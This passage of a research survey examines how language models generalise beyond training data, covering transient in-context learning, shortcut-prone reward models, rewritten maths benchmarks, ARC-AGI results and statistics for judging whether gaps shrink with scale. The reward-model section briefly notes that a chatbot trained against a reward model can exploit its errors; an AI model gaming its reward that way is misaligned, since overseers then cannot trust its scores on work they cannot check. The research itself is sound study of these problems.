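Longer training can also make a model lose a good solution it had already learned. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight labelled images followed by one without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

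To see which method a model used, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels that were valid only within one prompt. Accuracy on this test rose at first, which means the models were learning from the context, but then fell while the training loss kept improving. Most of their experiments ran for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

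Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Making it wider, so that each internal vector held more numbers, raised the peak and slowed the decline. Adding more characters did the same, perhaps because each one appeared less often and was harder to memorise. A penalty on large parameters was the most effective remedy, and seemed to stop the decline within the training times tested. A similar penalty made grokking happen sooner in the experiments on chaining facts.

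*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed explanation, using a simpler version of the task. Its two-layer transformers eventually combined memorization with in-context learning. They remembered which label belonged to a character, but could give it only if that label appeared in the prompt. The second layer hardly changed during the switch to this combined method. In the first layer, attention heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, which broke the induction mechanism. In-context learning persisted when the matching image in the prompt was identical to the final one, rather than another drawing of the same character.

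Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a more general explanation. They study prompts that give a few pairs of numbers x and y, related by y = βx plus some noise, and ask for y at a new x. Here β is the slope of a line. (Their own experiments use several numbers for each x.) The training prompts use only a fixed list of slopes, β₁ to β_T. The predictor with the lowest possible loss on such prompts estimates the slope as

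Σ wₜβₜ / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − βₜxᵢ)² / 2ε²)

and ε is the size of the noise. This is an average of the slopes on the list, with most of the weight on those that fit the prompt best. Suppose the list contains only 1 and 4, the noise is small, and a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The true slope is 2, so the answer at x = 3 should be 6. The formula puts nearly all the weight on a slope of 1 and gives about 3. Fitting a line to the two pairs would give about 6, but that method does slightly worse on the training prompts because it ignores the list.

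So the predictor with the lowest training loss fails on new slopes. Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel regression, a learning method simple enough for its behaviour to be calculated mathematically. As the training data grew, it first learned the average of the training slopes, then something close to fitting a line, and finally the formula above. In their account, a model generalises to new slopes because it hasn't yet finished fitting its training data, and the method it uses at that stage is roughly a simplified version of the one that memorises the list of training slopes.

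They also tested transformers, which memorised much later when the distribution of training tasks was closer to a bell curve, even without more tasks. This supports the theory, although the task is far simpler than language.

In-context learning has shown little sign so far of fading in large language models. The Pythia models in Niu and colleagues' study could still copy random sequences of common words almost perfectly at the end of training. Singh and colleagues suggest that natural language may delay the decline because it has so many rare words. When they made some characters much more common than others, in-context learning appeared later and faded more slowly, but when the distribution was very uneven, it never appeared.

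### Larger models on tests that expose shortcuts

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT models with 2 to 24 layers on effective robustness, which adjusts for differences in ID accuracy. Larger models were more robust on average at judging whether reviews were positive. On language inference, where the OOD tests included HANS, size made almost no difference. Increasing the pretraining text from 10 million to 1 billion tokens did improve robustness on inference. These results are averages over several test sets, so they don't establish how much larger models or more pretraining text helped on HANS.

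In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a wider range of tests on reward models with about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. These models compare two responses to an instruction and pick the one that follows it better, and developers use them to train chatbots. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, the researchers fine-tuned the models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another.

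In some pairs, the training and test data were very different. After fine-tuning on Python programming problems, the largest model chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Other pairs were designed to separate following instructions from something that usually goes with it. In one, the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. In another, the instructions offered the responder $100 to disobey them, and the model often picked the disobedient response.

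Accuracy improved with model size on the pairs that were merely different, but on average it didn't improve on the pairs designed to expose shortcuts. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the largest model had learned other features that usually accompany good responses, rather than how to recognise when a response follows an instruction. Testing only the first kind of pair would have suggested that larger models were getting better at recognising instruction-following.

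One such feature may be how closely a response resembles ordinary internet text. The researchers compared the largest model's choices with a baseline that picks whichever response the language model rated more probable before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test examples but was right on only 66%. As the models grew, their mistakes overlapped more with the baseline's. The cause is uncertain. If the models had learned to prefer probable responses from the fine-tuning data, the overlap should have been much larger when probability was a reliable cue in that data, but it depended only weakly on how reliable the cue was.

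After fine-tuning on up to 650 examples of the target task itself, the models were close to 100% accurate on most of the tests, so lack of ability can't explain most of the failures. This suggests that the failures are an artefact of how the models were trained, although a few hundred examples could also teach a model something new. The largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest, and all of them are small by current standards, so much larger ones may behave differently.

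Clymer and colleagues undertook the study because people can't reliably tell which of an AI system's answers are good when it does work they can't check, such as advanced research. Developers could train a reward model on tasks that people can check and hope that it applies the same standard to harder ones. But on every task that people can check, a model that rewards what a helpful person on the internet would say may give the same scores as one that rewards correct work. Their scores might differ only on tasks where nobody would notice the difference.

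It is hard to test directly whether a reward model has generalised to tasks where people don't know the answers. The paper proposes testing on similar changes where people do know the answers, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. Its results suggest that these tests need to show whether a reward model is applying the intended standard or a likely shortcut, because it can score highly on very different tasks and still fail seriously. High average accuracy may not be enough either, because a chatbot trained to get high scores from a reward model can learn to exploit the cases where the reward model is wrong, even if they are rare.

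Changing the fine-tuning method helped a little. On the 15 tests selected as the hardest, the best method used directions in the model's internal vectors to tell good responses from bad ones. It improved on the baseline three times as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, but this was only a quarter of the possible improvement. On six of the tests, it scored close to chance or worse.

### Data that make the shortcut harder to learn

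Changing the data can have a much larger effect. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to complete short patterns. After "red sky red, blue sea", the next word is "blue", because the pattern is ABA. After "red sky sky, blue sea" it is "sea", because the pattern is ABB. (The researchers used arbitrary tokens instead of words.)

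In some of the training sets, each token always had the same role. If colours are always A and places are always B, a model can learn to answer with the first word of the new pair when the third word is a colour, and the second when it is a place, without comparing the words in the example. The test swapped these roles. After "sky red sky, sea blue", the right answer is "sea", but the shortcut gives "blue" because the third word is a place.

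With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fixed roles failed this test despite nearly perfect in-distribution accuracy. Models with larger vocabularies passed, even when every token had a fixed role in training. The number of training prompts was the same in each case, so the improvement didn't come from more data. A likely reason is that a larger vocabulary gives the model more token roles to memorize if it uses the shortcut, while the procedure for comparing words stays the same. A network without attention showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

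Model size had a surprising effect in one of Li and Webb's experiments. They edited the model's internal vectors to replace the representation of one pattern with that of the other, then checked whether the answer changed to match. With only 50 tokens and no fixed roles, the standard model of 86 million parameters soon answered correctly, but the edit didn't begin to work until about 6.5 times as many steps. In a model with half a million parameters, the edit worked as soon as the model could do the task. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one found first.

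The language of a text can also be a shortcut. A Spanish text is more likely to mention Madrid than Berlin, so knowing the language helps a model guess a person's birthplace before it has learned anything about the person. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on invented facts in two artificial languages. Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

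Facts transferred only when the model represented the same fact in a similar way in both languages. In models that transferred poorly, representations separated by language early in training. The measured similarity between the two languages' representations had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy in the other language. Training on ten times as many facts or for ten times as long did not improve transfer.

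Other changes to the data did improve transfer. Balancing the data so that each city appeared equally often in both languages helped, even without more facts stated in both. Making the languages harder to tell apart, for example by splitting words into single characters, also helped. These artificial languages were just sets of sentence templates, but there is some evidence from real languages. In four open models of 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, answers were more consistent between English and languages that shared more tokens with English.

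*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether a model could use facts learned in English to answer questions in Persian. The researchers continued training the model on Persian text from which they had removed everything about the people and things in their questions, so it could know the answers only from English. On the harder version of the test, it answered correctly in both languages only 20.6% of the time. The paper concludes that the model transferred facts into Persian to a limited extent at most.

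### Modelling the whole input

A developer can also change what the model has to predict. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y for an input x. Once a shortcut predicts the label on most examples, the loss on them is low, so training on them does little to teach the model anything else. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the whole input for a given label, and chooses the label with the highest p(x|y) · p(y). Learning the shortcut alone doesn't make its loss low, because it has to predict the rest of the input as well.

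In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classified text using a language model trained with the correct label as the first token of each example. They put each possible label in front of a new text and chose the one that gave the text the lowest loss. The table compares this approach with ordinary training on one text dataset (CivilComments) and two image datasets (Waterbirds and Camelyon). The harder test for CivilComments and Waterbirds is the group of examples the classifier does worst on, typically one where the shortcut fails. For Camelyon, it is a set of tissue images from a new hospital.

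| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, harder test | Generative, ID | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |

On both image datasets, the generative classifier did better on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On the comments, the absolute gap fell from 37 points to 18, but more than half of that reduction came from lower ID accuracy. Accuracy on the worst group rose by eight points and was higher than the trend among ordinary classifiers would predict from the ID accuracy. The two kinds of classifier also had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

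## Rewritten and unpublished test problems for the largest models

The training data of the strongest current models is mostly secret, so researchers who want questions that are new to a model write their own or rewrite old ones. By 2024 the best models did about as well on newly written school arithmetic problems as on published ones. In early 2025 their scores still fell by 14 points or more on problems rewritten to need a different method. By late 2026 the leading models scored nearly perfectly on several tests designed to be new to them, but it is hard to say how much of that progress came from model size.

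### What a rewritten problem tests

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. One of them asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. A researcher who suspects that a model has memorized the answer, 624, could write a new problem of the same difficulty, perhaps about the price of shares. The researcher could also keep the problem but change James to Maria and 3 pages to 5, or make each letter a page longer than the last, so that multiplying the numbers no longer gives the answer.

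New problems, problems with changed names and numbers, and problems with changed structure measure different things, though people often treat them as the same test. A new problem of the same kind as the published ones is in-distribution. If a model does worse on it, the likely reason is that the published problems, or close copies, leaked into its training data. In that case, the drop is what learning theorists call the generalisation gap, not an ID–OOD gap. Changing names and numbers also keeps a problem in the same distribution, unless the new numbers are unusually large. Only changing the structure clearly shifts the distribution, because the method that usually goes with the problem's wording now fails.

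### New problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

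Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

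Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept leaked problems out of the training data for only its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it was trained on the old ones.

A model that can solve nearly every problem also gains little from leaked answers. Suppose two models have each memorised a tenth of a test. The leak adds about 5 points to the score of a model that could otherwise solve half the problems, but only half a point for one that could solve 95%. The drop in scores on rewritten or unpublished problems can therefore vanish as models improve, even if they have memorised just as much, so its absence doesn't show that the training data were clean.

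### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each template 50 times with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Each model's accuracy varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored above the centre of this spread, often by more than one standard deviation. The researchers suggested that leaked questions could explain the difference, and hypothesised that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

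The drop from the original questions was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models, including Gemma 2 9B. But another small model, Llama 3 8B, also had a negligible drop.

Chance can explain the variation between sets. If a model averages 80% and all questions are equally hard, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The questions differ in difficulty, which makes the expected gap smaller, but 12 or 15 points is still unremarkable. Mirzadeh and colleagues find it interesting that the scores vary at all, since every version of a question needs the same steps. But a pupil who knows the method and sometimes slips would also get varying scores. The spread shows that the models are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they can't reason.

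The lower average on the new versions is harder to dismiss. If the models' results were independent, the original score would fall above the centre for 21 or more of the 25 models by chance only about once in 2,200 tries. But the results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain easier numbers, nearly all the models would have done better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they chose ranges close to GSM8K's and that models still calculate accurately over the somewhat wider ranges they used. This makes arithmetic errors a less likely cause of the larger drops, though they could still account for a point or two.

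The same paper has stronger evidence of a weakness in 2024 models. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when problems included an added clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. That drop is far too large to be due to chance. The added clause also changes what the solver has to do, unlike new names and numbers.

### Problems that need a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of American high-school competition questions. Twelve PhD students edited each problem as little as possible to make a simple version, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it does not.

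For example, one original problem has ten people at a round table and asks for the probability that three chosen at random are sitting in a row, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem asks for the probability that the second presenter is sitting next to both of the others. The answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

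The table shows eight of the 18 models. The gaps are between the original and hard versions.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16 points | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 27 points | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 23 points | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 28 points | 41% |
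| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 21 points | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21 points | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14 points | 15% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16 points | 17% |

Gemma 2 9B and o1-mini have the same absolute gap, but Gemma loses more than half of its score and o1-mini about a sixth. In the table, stronger models have smaller relative gaps, and the two models trained to reason at length before answering have the smallest.

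The simple edits lowered most models' accuracy only slightly. The clearest exception was MetaMath-13B, whose scores fit the pattern expected from memorisation. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

The hard versions also require harder mathematics, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out, so even a model that had never trained on the originals would do worse on them. To separate this effect from memorisation, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as using the old method without checking that it still applied. If the 40% held for o1-mini's whole 16-point gap, memorisation would account for about 6 points and harder mathematics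 for the rest. The sample is small, and a model that makes this mistake may still be able to solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered the round-table question correctly in half of 20 attempts.

Huang and colleagues also didn't let the models run code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. People now often use models that can write and run such programs, which could narrow the gap in practice.

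### Unpublished physics problems

Much stronger models have appeared since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from researchers across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 with search and 31 without.

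Memorisation is a poor explanation for Astra's score. As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers was public, and all were numbers too specific to guess. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so a leak is possible, but it would have to cover a great many of the 50 problems to explain the score. In several cases, Astra's answer also differed from the expert's, and the expert then found an error in the original solution. A model repeating leaked solutions would have repeated those errors.

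The test has no matching set of familiar problems, so it can't measure an ID–OOD gap. It's also unclear how unfamiliar the problems are, because the methods may have been familiar even though the answers were new. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters, and the solutions use known techniques. Most of the models did nearly as well without the web, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorised large parts of the literature.

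If the problems count as OOD, a model that solves 98% of them can't have an absolute gap of more than two points. But the 98% comes from a single run on 50 problems, and Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be as low as about 89%.

Some errors by the other models resemble those in *MATH-Perturb*. One problem adapts a published calculation about gravity from five dimensions to four. With the paper available on the web, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used its five-dimensional formulas, which don't hold in four. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the question. It didn't make that mistake without web access. Astra's only failure with web access was on a problem that no model solved, which required working backwards from a curve to an equation that produces it. Testing models on both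 the published calculations and their adapted versions would provide the missing comparison.

### ARC-AGI and other kinds of scaling

Developers now scale up reinforcement learning and test-time computation as well as parameters and pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers, to train models to reason at length. Test-time computation is the work a model does after it receives a question, such as writing a longer chain of thought or producing many answers and taking a vote.

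ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019, gives some idea of what each kind of scaling contributes. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, and official scores use tasks that aren't public. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but has more complex rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and 300 for one in the second. The third version consists of small games without instructions, whose goal the player has to discover.

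Larger pretrained models scored only slightly higher on the first version of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that even the newest models did poorly in March 2026 when they answered without reasoning first.

Reasoning made a much larger difference. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much test-time computation, which roughly halved its errors. If the improvement was steady, each doubling of computation removed about 9% of the remaining errors. But OpenAI had also trained this model on three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

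In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that Grok 3 scored 5.5% without reasoning, while the smaller Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5% with it, at almost the same cost per task. A model designed for these puzzles can do well with very few parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7 million parameters that improves its answer over repeated passes, much as a looped transformer does. It scored 45% on the first version of the puzzles and 8% on the second.

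General-purpose models have since scored close to the maximum on all three versions. The table combines that 2025 comparison with figures from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's current leaderboard. The relative drop is the share of the ARC-AGI-1 score that a model loses on ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Relative drop | ARC-AGI-3 |
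|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | mid-2025 | 60.8% | 6.5% | 89% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | early 2026 | 90.5% | 54.2% | 40% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 7% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 31% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 15% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 3% | 100% |

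Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches in early 2026 and found that scores were two to three times lower on the second version than on the first, whatever the method. They took this as a sign of fundamental limitations in compositional generalisation. Within nine months, the strongest models had almost eliminated the drop. The drop was never a clean measure of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the second version is also harder for people; the average person who took it scored 60%.

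The puzzles may also have become more familiar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of possible tasks so densely that the private ones are no longer OOD. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, by design or by accident. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Scores can therefore rise without any improvement on unfamiliar inputs.

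ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for than earlier versions, and the leading models scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. It needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying every possible move. The private games are new to the models, but outsiders can't check how many similar games were in the training data.

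Part of the earlier gap came from how the foundation ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
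| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort setting from low to maximum added 45 points with the standard harness, but made little difference when the harness kept the reasoning. Someone who saw only the standard results would conclude that Astra fails on more than a third of the test and that thinking longer is the main remedy. There is some dispute about which set-up is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

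Lighter models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small do well on the first version of ARC-AGI and almost completely fail on the third. Size alone may not explain this, because they can also differ from the leading models in their data, reinforcement learning and test-time computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Vahdati and colleagues note that larger models score higher within each version, but that nobody can tell whether this comes from better reasoning or from training data that resemble the test. Isolating the effect of size would take a series of models like Pythia, trained the same way on the same data at every size, but with reasoning training and at the scale of the strongest current models.

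## What a gap that stops shrinking can show

A gap that looks flat as models grow or train for longer is, on its own, weak evidence of a capability limit. The gap may still be shrinking too slowly for the test to detect. If it has stopped shrinking, the cause could be the training data, the objective, the architecture, the learning rate or the test itself, and only some of these would make the gap a capability limit.

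### A floor or a slow decline

Suppose the gap depends on the number of parameters, N, as

G(N) = G∞ + a·N^(−α)

where G∞ is the level that the gap approaches in very large models, a sets the size of the part that scale can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. To say that scale can't close a gap is to say that G∞ is above zero.

The table compares two invented gaps, in percentage points, over the range of model sizes that Niu and colleagues studied. The first has no floor and an α of 0.05. The second has a floor of 8 points and an α of about 0.44.

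| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.9 billion | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| 12 billion | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 1.2 trillion | 6.7 | 8.1 |

The two gaps differ by at most about a quarter of a point up to 12 billion parameters, although only one would eventually vanish. A decline without a floor would be of little practical use, since halving the gap would take about a million times as many parameters. But it would still mean that the gap is not a capability limit in the strict sense.

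Ordinary tests are too small to detect such a decline. If a model's accuracy is near 90% and the test has 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points. The change in the gap between two models depends on four accuracies, so its standard error is twice as large, about 1.9 points. The gap without a floor falls by only 1.6 points between the smallest and largest models, so comparing those two can't distinguish a slow decline from a permanent floor. Even if both models had a measured gap of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the change would include a fall of 3.7 points. A gap falling at that rate would halve with every 150-fold increase in size.

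Fitting one trend through all six Pythia sizes lowers the standard error of the change only to about 1.6 points, because the models in the middle of the range add little information about the slope. Pooling ten pairs of tests instead of using one would lower the standard error to about 0.5 points, and the slow decline would be three times as large as that. This assumes that the gap follows the same trend in every pair. If it closed in some pairs and widened in others, the pooled gap could be flat even though every individual gap changed.

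Researchers can also gain precision by testing models on the same questions, because models tend to find the same questions hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

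Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points. Wang also warns that a curve of scores during training reuses the same questions at every checkpoint. A smooth, flat curve therefore doesn't show how much the result would change with other questions.

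Adding more questions can't reduce the variation between training runs, which may depend on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. Larger models diverged and then became more alike again late in training, but smaller models never did. Predictions for rare tokens also converged less reliably than those for common ones. If one small model is compared with one large model on unfamiliar inputs, the small model's result is therefore likely to be noisier.

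Training settings can distort the trend too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible with only four combinations of settings at each size, but 256 gave an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying the same few settings at every size will usually leave the small models further from their best, and part of any trend in the gap will then come from this difference in tuning.

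Fitting the formula to more models may still not reveal the floor. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studied loss curves with the same form, a floor plus one or more declining terms. In an artificial example, two curves fitted the data to within 1% of the best possible fit. But when extrapolated to 300 times the training range, they differed by a factor of about 75 in how much computation a model would need to reach a given loss. On four published sets of results, the researchers found curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method but differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. The problem is worse for a gap in loss, because the final gap is the difference between two uncertain floors.

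Finally, accuracy can stay flat while a model improves. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, a Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. But its loss on the correct answers still fell along the usual curve as its loss on ordinary text fell. Reporting both accuracy and loss helps readers avoid blaming the model for a limit of the scoring.

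### Six causes and how to test for them

If larger and repeated tests confirm that the gap is flat, the next step is to change one part of the experiment at a time. Each of the following causes suggests a different change:

| Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The training data don't cover what the test requires | Change the data and keep the model size fixed |
| Several solutions satisfy the training objective equally well | Repeat the training with new seeds |
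| The architecture stores knowledge where a later step can't use it | Change the architecture and keep the data fixed |
| The learning rate has become too low for much further learning | Restart the schedule |
| The test inputs were barely present in training | Fine-tune on a few OOD examples |
| The test doesn't draw out an ability that the model has | Allow written steps |

A plateau can have more than one of these causes, and one experiment can remove several at once. For example, extra training data may add missing combinations and also make rare tokens less rare.

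### Changing the data

If new data close the gap in a model of the same size, the plateau came from the training, and the architecture can represent a solution that works on the test. The comparison is easiest to interpret when both training sets are the same size, so that only their content differs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that write short programs. A model trained on a diverse mixture solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt, whether the problems came from that mixture or from other distributions. With narrower training data, the success rate fell to about 10% on some unfamiliar distributions.

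Doing well on an OOD test after a change of training data doesn't show that a model generalises better to other unfamiliar inputs, because the new data may have made the test familiar. To check this, researchers need a second OOD test that still differs from the new data. If changing the data doesn't close the gap, they may have added the wrong data. For example, more sentences of the same structure did little to teach Qin and colleagues' models the hierarchical rule.

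In some artificial tasks, researchers can check in advance whether the training data are sufficient to determine the answers for unfamiliar inputs, for example with Chang and colleagues' measure of coverage. If no learner could work out those answers from the data, a plateau on those inputs is permanent for that dataset, but it isn't evidence of a weakness in the model.

### Different models with the same loss

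A gap can also persist in a model that has done everything its training objective rewards. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make this argument formally. A model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the true probability of a text x, q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible texts. A text with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore agree on every text that could occur in training, disagree completely about how to continue any other text, and have exactly the same loss. Even unlimited data from the same source wouldn't show which is better. In statistical terms, the model's behaviour on those other texts is non-identifiable.

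The researchers consider strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding "bb". The training data don't determine whether it should. When given prompts that broke the second rule, a transformer trained on such strings followed the first in 43.7% of its answers, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers then trained two more models with an additional objective, which encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original model, but they followed the first rule at very different rates on these prompts.

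In real language, few texts have a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also consider texts that are very improbable. They start from a mathematical model of text for which other researchers had proved that in-context learning works. For any ε above zero, they construct a second model that exceeds the lowest possible loss by no more than ε but gives the wrong answer to long prompts of worked examples. The two models differ only on a few very rare sequences. Suppose that on one in a billion training predictions, a model gives the correct token a probability of 1% instead of 90%. Its loss on those predictions is 4.5 nats higher, but its average loss rises by only 4.5 billionths of a nat.

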